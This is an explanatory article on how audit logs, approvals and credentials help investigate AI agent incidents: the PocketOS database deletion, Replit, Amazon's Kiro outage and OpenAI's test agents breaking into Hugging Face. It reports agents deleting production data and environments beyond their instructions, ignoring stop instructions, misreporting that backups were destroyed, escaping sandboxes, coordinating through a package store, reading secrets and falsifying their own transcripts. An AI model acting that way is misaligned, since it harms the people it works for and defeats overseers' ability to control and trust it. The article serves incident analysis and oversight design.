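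Cooper's first reply conflicts with what Railway's staff already knew. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API call. The customer asked Railway for any surviving copy in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, that the API documentation warned of this, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The API therefore behaved as documented when it deleted PocketOS's data, although Cooper may not have known about this behaviour.

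The same employee didn't mention any disaster copies, and PocketOS waited more than a day to learn whether one could be used. Abdelwahab writes that the backups looked unavailable because the deletion cascaded to them, and that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. He doesn't say whether Railway restored the data from the backups on the volume or from the offsite copies, and only Railway's storage records could show which it used.

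### Conflicting reports of the instructions

Crane maintains that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Techzine follows him in saying that the agent acted without explicit instructions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead says the agent was performing a "routine infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains no such command. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. The accountancy body ICAEW says the agent was performing "various system support tasks" while Crane watched.

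The differences affect how to prevent a repeat. If someone had told the agent to clean up unused resources, deletion was part of the job and the agent chose the wrong target. The remedy would be clearer instructions and a check on which resources are in use. If nobody had mentioned deletion, clearer instructions would help much less, because the agent had added a destructive step of its own.

Crane's version is the most credible of these, since he was there and the others seem to retell his post. But he has an interest in the answer, because he blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers. His post includes the agent's final command and its apology but not the conversation before them. A few lines of the transcript would probably show what the task was.

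### Why the confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared a volume. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

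Like any self-report, this one was generated from the text in the model's context, which by then included the deletion, the rules and a question from an upset customer. The model could not look up the cause of the earlier call, because the harness records text, not causes. A stranger with the same transcript could write a very similar confession. The answer also depends on the question. If Crane had asked whether Railway's token page was misleading, he would probably have received an equally fluent paragraph about Railway's mistakes.

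Reasoning that the model wrote before the call, such as "this is the staging volume, so it is safe to delete", would be better evidence, though still not proof. The model would have written it before anyone knew the outcome or assigned blame.

An agent's self-report is more useful once an investigator separates its claims about events from its claims about motives. No log can confirm that the Replit agent "panicked", but logs can be used to check what happened. The list of tool calls would show whether the agent in the Railway case opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. In the Replit case, the database's query log, if Replit kept one, would show whether queries came back empty just before the deletion.

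The quoted rule fits the case less well than the confession suggests. It forbids destructive *git* commands, such as a forced push, unless the user requests them, but the agent deleted the data through a web request to a cloud provider. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of the rule. Still, an engineer who took the confession at face value might conclude that the agent had ignored a clear ban on deleting volumes, when that ban may never have been written down. Crane reports that PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project but doesn't quote them.

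Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that nobody should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately, and that such a forceful apology would make its writer suspect that he had made a mistake himself. Gizmodo also found odd spacing and punctuation in the published text of the apology. Lost line breaks would explain some of it, but readers can't compare the text with an original.

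Other accounts stated as fact what the agent's confession had left open. The agent wrote only that it had not checked whether the environments shared a volume, but LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* reported that it had deleted "a shared storage volume" used by both. The agent could equally have picked the ID of a volume that only production used. A shared volume would point to a fault in how PocketOS had set up its environments, and a wrong ID to a fault in how the agent chose its target. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab establishes which happened.

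Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, rather than relying on it. Users still receive such apologies. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### Who held the records

Four facts would settle most disputes about these cases: what the person asked for, which credential the agent used, exactly what it sent, and whether anybody approved it.

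| Fact | Record | Holder, PocketOS | Holder, Replit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Transcript, including standing rules | PocketOS; probably Cursor, perhaps the model's provider | Replit; Lemkin could see the conversation |
| Credential | Token settings and the log of token use | Railway; PocketOS had the file with the token | Replit |
| Arguments | Tool call; the API's or database's own log | PocketOS or Cursor for the call, Railway for the request it received | Replit |
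| Approval | Permission settings and the harness's log of prompts | PocketOS or Cursor | Replit |

The entries on holders are partly inferred from who ran which system, because none of the companies has published a full list of its records.

Replit could in principle have reconstructed the whole event from its own agent and database logs, but outsiders would have had to trust a company with a commercial interest in defending its product. In the PocketOS case, the records were spread over several companies, which makes a false account harder to maintain but also means that nobody could see all of them. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

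The largest gap concerns approval. Cursor can ask before it runs a command, but users can let commands run without a prompt. Crane quotes Cursor's marketing on human approval and complains that Railway asked for no confirmation, but he doesn't say how he had set up Cursor's prompts. Cursor worked as configured if he had allowed all commands in advance, but it had a serious fault if it should have asked and didn't. An approval field like the one in the push example would distinguish these cases.

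Railway keeps an audit log, which it announced in its *Feedback* thread as "a full paper trail". According to its documentation, an entry includes the project, the environment, details of the change and the actor, who can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own system. The log has no actor type for an agent or a token, so a deletion made with Crane's token would presumably appear as an action by Crane.

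Other providers record more than Railway does. Modal's *Audit Logs* distinguish people from service accounts and include the network address and whether the request came from the website or from code. The website builder Webflow can record an API token as the actor and give the token's name. If Railway's log had done the same, Crane could have learned within minutes which credential the agent had used, from an entry such as "custom-domains token deleted a volume". The entry still wouldn't have shown that an agent was using the token, because recording that requires a separate identity for each agent.

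### Writing the entry before the call

A harness that logs a call only afterwards records a deletion when there is nothing left to inspect. For destructive calls it should write the entry first, in a fixed order:

1. The harness looks up what the call would affect.
2. It sends an entry with the call and the result of the lookup to the log, and waits for confirmation that the log has stored it.
3. It runs the call, or holds it for approval.
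4. It adds the outcome under the same number.

If the log does not confirm, the harness refuses the call. Applied to a case like PocketOS, the entry might look like this (all values are invented):

```
No. 5518, before the call, 14:07:31 UTC
  task         fix the login error in staging
  credential   token "custom-domains", account-wide
  action       volumeDelete
  target       volume 9e41c07a = "bookings-db", PRODUCTION
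  backups      7, all on the same volume
  approval     none

No. 5518, after the call, 14:07:40 UTC
  result       deleted
```

The lookup makes this entry better than a copy of the command. The real command contained an ID that began with 3d2c42fb, but nothing in it showed that the volume belonged to production, so someone asked to approve it would have had little information to judge it by. In the invented entry, the task mentions staging but the target is in production, and even a simple rule could stop a call with that mismatch.

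If an entry has no outcome, the harness or the machine failed partway, and somebody has to check whether the deletion happened. Databases use the same method to survive crashes. They write each change to a write-ahead log before they alter their main files, and after a restart they use the log to finish or discard incomplete changes.

This only works if the harness recognises a call as destructive. A search for "delete" would have caught the PocketOS command but, like the hook that looks for `rm -rf`, would miss the same request inside a script. The cloud provider can recognise destructive calls more reliably, because its API must identify each operation before performing it. Railway's API now accepts a deletion request at once but keeps the data for 48 hours. For deletions made in the dashboard, Railway also emails a link that a person can use to restore the volume within that time.

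### Keeping logs and backups out of reach

PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the volume they were meant to protect. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent's logs are vulnerable in the same way if a company stores them on a server that the agent's credential can delete. One mistaken command can then delete both the data and the logs.

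The damage an agent can do depends on the most powerful credential it can find, which may not be the one its user gave it. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file. A company should therefore list every credential on the machines where the agent runs, work out what each can delete, and keep logs and backups where none of those credentials can delete them. Moving PocketOS's backups to a second Railway project would not have been enough, because an account-wide token covers every workspace its owner belongs to, as Abdelwahab explains. The backups needed to be in another account, preferably with another provider.

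*Litestream backups for Datasette Cloud (and weeknotes)* describes how Willison backs up his customers' databases. A program called Litestream continuously copies each database's write-ahead log to separate storage, so a restored copy should be at most a few seconds out of date. Willison can also restore an earlier state from within a set period, which matters after a mistaken deletion because a live copy without history would copy the deletion too.

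Litestream needs a credential that can read and write the backup storage, and Willison worried about what would happen if that credential leaked. An agent on the same machine might find it. Restricting each credential to one customer's files limits the damage, and many storage services can refuse to delete or overwrite a file before a set date. A harness that writes an action log needs even less access, because it only has to add entries and never has to change or delete them.

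The recoveries in both cases support this rule. Replit's saved versions survived, despite the agent's reply that it had destroyed them all. Railway had copies that PocketOS could not see, and at least the offsite ones were not on the deleted volume. Neither Lemkin nor Crane had arranged this protection himself, and a company shouldn't count on its provider to have done so.

### Would narrower permissions matter more?

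A sceptic could argue that limiting an agent's permissions matters more than logging its actions. With a token that could only edit domains, PocketOS's agent would have received an error message and the company would have kept its bookings. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticised Railway for the token's unrestricted permissions and PocketOS for storing it with the code. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one person replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file.

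The people closest to the incidents seem to agree. Crane ends his post with five demands: confirmations that an agent can't complete, narrower tokens, separate backups, published recovery times, and safety measures beyond the system prompt. Neither these demands nor the changes Masad announced concern logs, and Railway's response centred on delayed deletion and clearer token choices.

The objection is correct about prevention. A written rule works only if the model follows it, and Crane cites a Cursor case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the model ignores its instructions. A small company with one free afternoon should spend it removing stray tokens, restricting the rest and moving its backups.

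But narrow permissions depend on someone knowing what each credential can do, and Crane didn't know. Logs can help people find excess permissions before an accident. If a token can delete volumes but has only been used to edit domains, 40 times in six months, its owner can replace it with a weaker one. Without a log of token use, the owner may hesitate to restrict a token that some forgotten script might need.

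Permissions also cannot cover every case, because agents need some dangerous permissions to do their work. Lemkin's agent had to write to a database to build his app. Separating development from production removes the worst risk, but somebody still has to update the production database, and a permitted update can be wrong. Railway's MCP server has a similar limit. It offers agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, but an agent with a shell and an old token on disk could still send the request with `curl`. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue holds only if the agent has no other way to send requests.

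Permissions should come first, but they don't replace the log, because they are of little help in working out what happened after a deletion. A token's scope shows what the agent could have done, but Crane's lawyers, Cursor's engineers and PocketOS's customers need to know what somebody asked for and who approved it. A log entry written before a destructive call helps with both prevention and investigation, since the harness that writes it can also block the call.

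## An operations agent and an outage at Amazon Web Services

A DevOps (development and operations) agent has access to production because its job requires it, unlike PocketOS's agent, which reached production data with a stray token. A DevOps agent diagnoses faults in running systems and changes the infrastructure to fix them. If an alarm goes off because a website is slow, the agent might read the error logs, find a server with a full disk, delete old files and restart the service. To do this, it needs many of an on-call engineer's permissions, including some that could take the whole website down.

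### The Kiro outage

On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times published a report about Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers in mid-December 2025. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to running systems, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

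The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS bills, in one of AWS's 39 Regions (groups of data centres in one area). AWS told The Decoder that the Region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

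The two accounts agree on the affected service, since the Financial Times mentions an internal postmortem about cost management features. Only the newspaper's sources give the figure of 13 hours, while Amazon calls the event "brief" without giving a duration. Amazon alone identifies the Region. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment.

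The details of a second reported outage, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, are less clear. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

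### Which records would settle it

Amazon has published none of its logs from December, but it probably holds, or held, all the records that matter.

| Question | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Did the engineer ask for a deletion, or did Kiro choose it? | Transcript of the Kiro session |
| Did Kiro ask before it deleted anything? | Kiro's settings and its approval record |
| What was deleted, when, and with which role? | Cloud audit log |
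| Who gave the role its permissions, and what should it have had? | History of changes to the role |
| How long was Cost Explorer unavailable? | The service's own error and traffic measurements |

The approval record matters because AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation by default and lets users choose which actions it can take without asking. If the engineer had switched the prompts off, nobody may have seen the deletion before it happened. "User error" would be a much better description if the engineer had clicked "allow" on the deletion.

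Even complete records might not end the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what counts as the cause. If the transcript showed that the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro chose the deletion, and the role's history showed that nobody had intended the role to have such broad permissions, the newspaper's sources and Amazon would both have their facts right. Either a narrower role or a better choice by the model would have prevented the outage.

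Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers shouldn't have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not". This supports Amazon's account. Mandatory peer review for production access, one of the safeguards AWS added afterwards, is a sensible response to a person's mistake too, although The Decoder argues that the safeguards fit poorly with an explanation of user error. Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence" is less convincing. It would be true only if an engineer working by hand had been about as likely to delete the environment, and Amazon has published no evidence of this.

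The internal postmortem would help, but people write postmortems after the event and can revise them. A similar dispute in March 2026 concerned outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing fact. The document's version history could show who made the edit, but checking whether the edit was right would require the logs of the outages.

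### What CloudTrail records

An engineer usually works in AWS through a role, a named set of permissions that people and programs can take on for a limited time. She logs in, AWS issues temporary credentials for the role, and the command-line program on her laptop uses them to sign each request. AWS checks the signature, looks up what the role allows, and performs or refuses the request.

CloudTrail then adds a log entry with the time, service, operation, Region, network address the request came from, and role with its session name. The entry usually also contains the request's parameters and any error. One field names the program that sent the request, but the program supplies that name itself. Entries typically arrive minutes after the request.

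An agent on the engineer's laptop can use the same credentials and the same command-line program. If Ms Okafor's agent deletes a test copy of a web shop, the entry might look like this, in simplified form and with invented values:

```
role       ops-admin
session    m.okafor
program    aws-cli
action     DeleteStack
target     web-shop-test
result     success
```

Every line is correct, but as with the git push, the entry doesn't show whether she or the agent sent the request. If AWS engineers ran Kiro with their own roles, as the Financial Times's account suggests, CloudTrail alone may not have distinguished Kiro's requests from theirs. An investigator would then have had to match the request times against Kiro's own records.

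By default, CloudTrail logs requests that manage resources, such as creating a server or changing a role, but not individual reads of stored files. AWS keeps this default history for 90 days, so a customer who wants to investigate older events has to arrange longer storage.

### What a Kubernetes audit log records

Many companies run their applications on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across a group of servers called a cluster. People, agents and Kubernetes's own components make changes through one program, the API server, which can log every request. An audit entry contains the user name, the operation, the object and its location in the cluster, the time, the response, and whether the access rules allowed the request. The operator chooses how much detail to keep. If a company sets up its own cluster, the API server writes no audit log until the operator supplies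 an audit policy.

CloudTrail doesn't record what happens inside a Kubernetes cluster. If a DevOps agent enlarges a server group in AWS and then restarts an application in Kubernetes, its actions therefore appear in two logs, often under two different names.

Kubernetes also records one decision as several log entries. Suppose an agent reduces an application from three running copies to none. The log records the agent's request to change the number. Kubernetes's controllers, background programs that make the cluster match its settings, then delete the three copies, and the log lists those deletions under the controllers' accounts. To someone who searches for the deletions, Kubernetes appears to have removed a healthy application, and they have to trace the deletions back to the agent's request.

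If the agent opens a shell inside a container, the audit log records the opening but not the commands typed afterwards. Those commands appear only in the agent's own records or in a process log, like the one that would record `curl` running during an installation.

### Naming both the agent and the person

A company could give the agent its own role, which separates the agent's actions from the engineers' but can hide who requested them. Ellin (2026), in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, describes an agent that lists a user's storage at her request and appears in CloudTrail under a name like `agentcore-bot`. If forty people use that agent, the entry doesn't show which of them made the request. The problem is real, although Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a product to address it.

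The entry needs both identities. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows one way to get them for an agent on an engineer's laptop:

1. The agent starts a command. Claude Code, Codex and Amp, another coding assistant, each pass their session identifier to the command in an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit from the program that started them.
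2. When the command needs AWS credentials, a helper program looks for these variables and sends what it finds to the company's identity provider, the server that vouches for its users. A feature of macOS 27 allows the server to verify that the request came from an unmodified copy of the helper.
3. The identity provider signs a token that names the person, the agent and the session.
4. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and includes those names in the CloudTrail entries for requests made with them.

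Steele's published entry includes the role `agent-creds-demo`, the person `aidan`, the agent `amp`, the agent's session identifier and the laptop's serial number. If a storage bucket is deleted, an investigator can trace the deletion directly to the session in which it happened. The company can also write rules that let an engineer read certain files but block her agent from reading them.

The method works only if the agent cooperates. An agent could start a command without the variables, and its request would then look like the engineer's. Steele acknowledges this, and recommends the method more for improving operations than for locking them down. An AI wrote his demonstration code, and he hasn't reviewed it closely. Some agents don't need to be detected this way, because they reach AWS through MCP servers that AWS runs. AWS marks every request these servers pass on, but not requests from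 MCP servers that customers run.

When an agent hands work to others, the record needs more than that agent's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from the person, through the organisation that deploys the agent, to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tool. In a well-built system, each link can pass on only authority it already has, and preferably less. A valid credential therefore justifies an action only if the person at the start of the chain delegated that action for that task.

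With a narrower role and a recorded chain, the entry for the web shop might change to this (again invented):

```
role         ops-agent (may restart, may not delete)
person       m.okafor
agent        incident-agent, session 8817
sub-agent    disk-cleaner, started by incident-agent
action       DeleteStack
target       web-shop-test
result       refused
```

The chain should come from signed tokens, because an agent could write anything into a free-text field. The refusal in the last line comes from the narrower role, not the better record.

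AWS has begun to sell parts of this. In November 2026 it added a recording function to WorkSpaces for AI agents, a service in which agents operate office programs by clicking and typing on a virtual desktop. 최 (2026) reports in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* that the service authenticates the agent and the employee separately and logs both. It can also take a screenshot just before each action and add an AI-written summary. The screenshots are better evidence than the summary, which can contain the same kinds of errors as a self-report.

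On 1 December AWS announced IAM for Agents, which is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) cautions that the announcements don't explain how these identities will relate to existing roles. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote in November that an agent should have no more permissions than the employee it works for, and that many jobs call for fewer. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026) that agents are harder to control outside AWS, where a large company runs them on several clouds and applications. She also advised customers to test independently whether a provider's controls work.

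### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent, a DevOps agent for Microsoft's cloud, comes with an action log switched on. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, which the agent's software writes to a database in the customer's own Azure account. Four of them matter most here:

| Event | Written when | Fields that Microsoft lists |
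| --- | --- | --- |
| `AgentToolExecution` | A tool call starts or ends | Start or end, tool name, arguments, result (at the end only), sub-agent, call number |
| `AgentAzCliExecution` | The agent runs an Azure command | None beyond the shared fields |
| `ApprovalDecision` | A person approves or rejects a proposed action | None beyond the shared fields |
| `IncidentActivitySnapshot` | The agent handles an incident | Severity, status, times, affected service, whether the agent fixed it, autonomous or review mode |

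Every event also has the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, a timestamp and a trace identifier.

The call number links the start and end of each call, so unfinished calls are easy to find. The mode field shows whether the agent handled an incident alone or worked under review.

The log has less information about the people involved and the agent's reasons. The shared fields don't include a person, so a customer should check whether an approval event contains the approver's name and the exact command before relying on it. Microsoft promises that customers can see why the agent acted, but the fields for a model call only cover such things as the model, the conversation and the amount of text. The tool arguments and the agent's chat messages may suggest a reason, but they can't replace the full transcript.

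Azure also keeps an Activity Log of operations on resources, which is the target-side log here. It covers changes to the agent and to the database that holds the agent's events. If someone deleted that database, the action log would be lost, but the Activity Log should still contain a record of the deletion.

### What an approval record should contain

Kiro's default approval prompt and the second approval that was missing at AWS are separate controls. An engineer who starts Kiro and then approves its proposal has answered the prompt, but has also made the whole decision alone. A record that contains only "approved" doesn't show whether the approver was that engineer or a colleague. The record should name both the person who started the task and the person who approved the action.

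The record should also show whether the approver saw "Apply changes to environment 4f1c?" or "Delete the production billing environment?" The harness can store the text of the approval prompt with the exact command, and refuse to run any other command.

Infrastructure can change between approval and execution. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of an idle server at 17:00 and the agent deletes it at 09:00 the next day. Somebody may have started using it overnight. An approval should therefore expire, perhaps after ten minutes, and the record should include the times of both approval and execution.

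None of this proves that the approver thought about the request. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The time between prompt and click gives a rough indication of whether the approver read the request, since an engineer who approves thirty changes in a minute has probably not read them.

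### Reconciling 200 calls with 212

Suppose a DevOps agent with its own role works for an hour, and its action log contains 200 calls to the cloud provider, while the provider's log contains 212 requests under the same role.

The investigator first matches individual entries, not totals. It is best to match them by the request number the provider returns with each response, if the harness saved it. Otherwise the investigator has to use the time, operation and target. In this example, each of the 200 calls has one match, and 12 requests are left over.

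| Source of the extra requests | Number | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retries: the provider refused a request as too frequent and the client software sent it again | 5 | Same operation and parameters seconds apart, with an error on the earlier attempt |
| A script: one tool call made four requests | 3 | Same address, within the running time of that call |
| The provider's own services: one of them created resources on the agent's behalf | 2 | The entry names the service as the sender |
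| The harness checking its credentials at the start | 1 | An identity request before the first tool call |
| Unknown | 1 | An address that none of the agent's machines uses |

The first eleven requests are harmless once explained, although somebody should check what the script did. The last could have come from an engineer who borrowed the agent's credential to test something, from a thief, or from a program that the agent had started earlier on another machine. The provider's log doesn't show which, but it gives the investigator an address and a time to pursue. The unexplained request is also a good reason to replace the credential at once.

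Matching totals would have proved little. If ten of the 200 calls had failed before they reached the provider, there would be 22 extra requests to explain, not 12. Those ten calls would also be worth checking, because the agent might have reported success for a change that never happened. The investigator also has to know what the provider doesn't log. If CloudTrail isn't logging file reads, none of the agent's reads will appear there.

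This matching works poorly when the agent shares a role with a person. If the agent had used Ms Okafor's role, the provider's log would also contain her own requests from that hour, and a suspicious request would be easy to mistake for one of hers. When the agent has its own role, a program can do most of the matching every few minutes and alert a person only about requests it can't match.

### Three correct entries and one outage

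Reconciliation finds actions that are missing from a log, but it doesn't help when the service fails even though the log describes every action correctly. A hypothetical web shop has ten servers, each of which can open up to 20 connections to a shared database. The database accepts 400 connections, and the servers can open at most 200 in total.

On Monday an agent finds customers waiting for a free database connection and raises each server's connection limit to 30, so the ten servers can open 300. On Wednesday another agent looking for savings moves the database to a cheaper machine that accepts 310. On Friday evening sales rise, and an ordinary scaling program adds an eleventh server. The servers now try to open 330 connections, the database refuses some of them, and customers get errors at checkout.

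The outage required all three changes. With only the first two, the servers would have needed 300 of the 310 available connections. Without the cheaper machine, they would have needed 330 of 400, and without Monday's change, 220 of 310.

The audit log contains three accurate entries, each with a role, a time, a target and the result "success". An engineer who looks for the last change before the errors will find the scaling program, which worked as it always has. If she removed the eleventh server, the shop would recover, but it would fail again on the next busy evening. Asking which agent caused the outage doesn't help much either, because each change was reasonable when the agent made it.

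Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. If a team's agents make 50 changes a week, those changes form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. Approving changes one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a careful reviewer could have approved all three. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

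A simpler measure is to have each agent record the facts its change depends on. Monday's entry could include "safe while the database accepts at least 300 connections and there are ten servers". A program could then check such conditions whenever somebody changes the database or the number of servers, and it would have raised an alert on Friday as the eleventh server started. The agent won't always identify the right condition in advance. But even if no program checks it, a recorded condition would give the engineer a better place to start than the word "success".

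## The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the records they left

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some of them falsified parts of their own transcripts. The records in the earlier cases had gaps, but nobody accused an agent of falsifying them. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each reconstructed the July events from different records.

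The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store.

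ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, began leaving messages there, and eventually found a way to reach the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

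### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it could connect to. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

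Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff found an account, repositories and plugins that nobody had authorised. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It resumed its security tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service.

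More logging would probably not have changed either decision. On 27 June the staff already knew which test was responsible and how the agents were communicating. But a port sweep is ordinary in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a side effect of normal work. By 5 July the damage was obvious, and OpenAI treated it mainly as a security fault to fix. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

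Until the July repairs, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so Artifactory's log could show that an agent had uploaded a file, but the credential didn't identify which one. To find out, an investigator had to match the upload to a transcript, much as AWS would have had to match Kiro's requests to its session.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, revealed the attack by linking several signals. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day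 of the week.

At this point Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intruder's actions and recognised an autonomous agent system, but it couldn't identify the intruder or the model. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but nobody there had connected them with the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual requests to an identity service, and staff traced these to ExploitGym as well. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

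The next day, OpenAI's staff examined files from a storage account that the agents had used at another company. They found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the exchange between the two companies as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

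Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The storage account's credential had leaked publicly, so someone other than OpenAI's agents could have used the account. A hostname can appear in an attacker's files for many reasons. The two credentials are better evidence because Hugging Face had independently identified the same ones as stolen. Together, the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

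No trace identifier connected the two companies' records, and an intruding agent has no reason to send one. The investigators could match the credentials only because OpenAI's staff had preserved the files before removing them from public view. The match came nine days after Hugging Face's internal data was first disclosed on 11 July.

### One action every 22 seconds

On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's companion page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds over 107 hours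 and 46 minutes.

The pace varied a lot. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the gaps are derived from those counts.

| Day | Actions | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

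Most of the evidence came from an online sandbox for running code, which a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It matched the logs to commands and compared them with its own platform's records.

The comparison was necessary because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could in principle have changed its logs. Actions that appear only in those logs are therefore less certain than actions that also appear in Hugging Face's own records, which are well supported.

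A third record covers part of the busiest period. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team's monitoring found two public repositories that the agents used to pass files. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The team's own system had recorded the upload times, the first just after 17:00 UTC on 11 July and the last at about 01:40 the next morning. The agents could not control these timestamps, which makes them a useful check on the other two logs, but only for those eight and a half hours.

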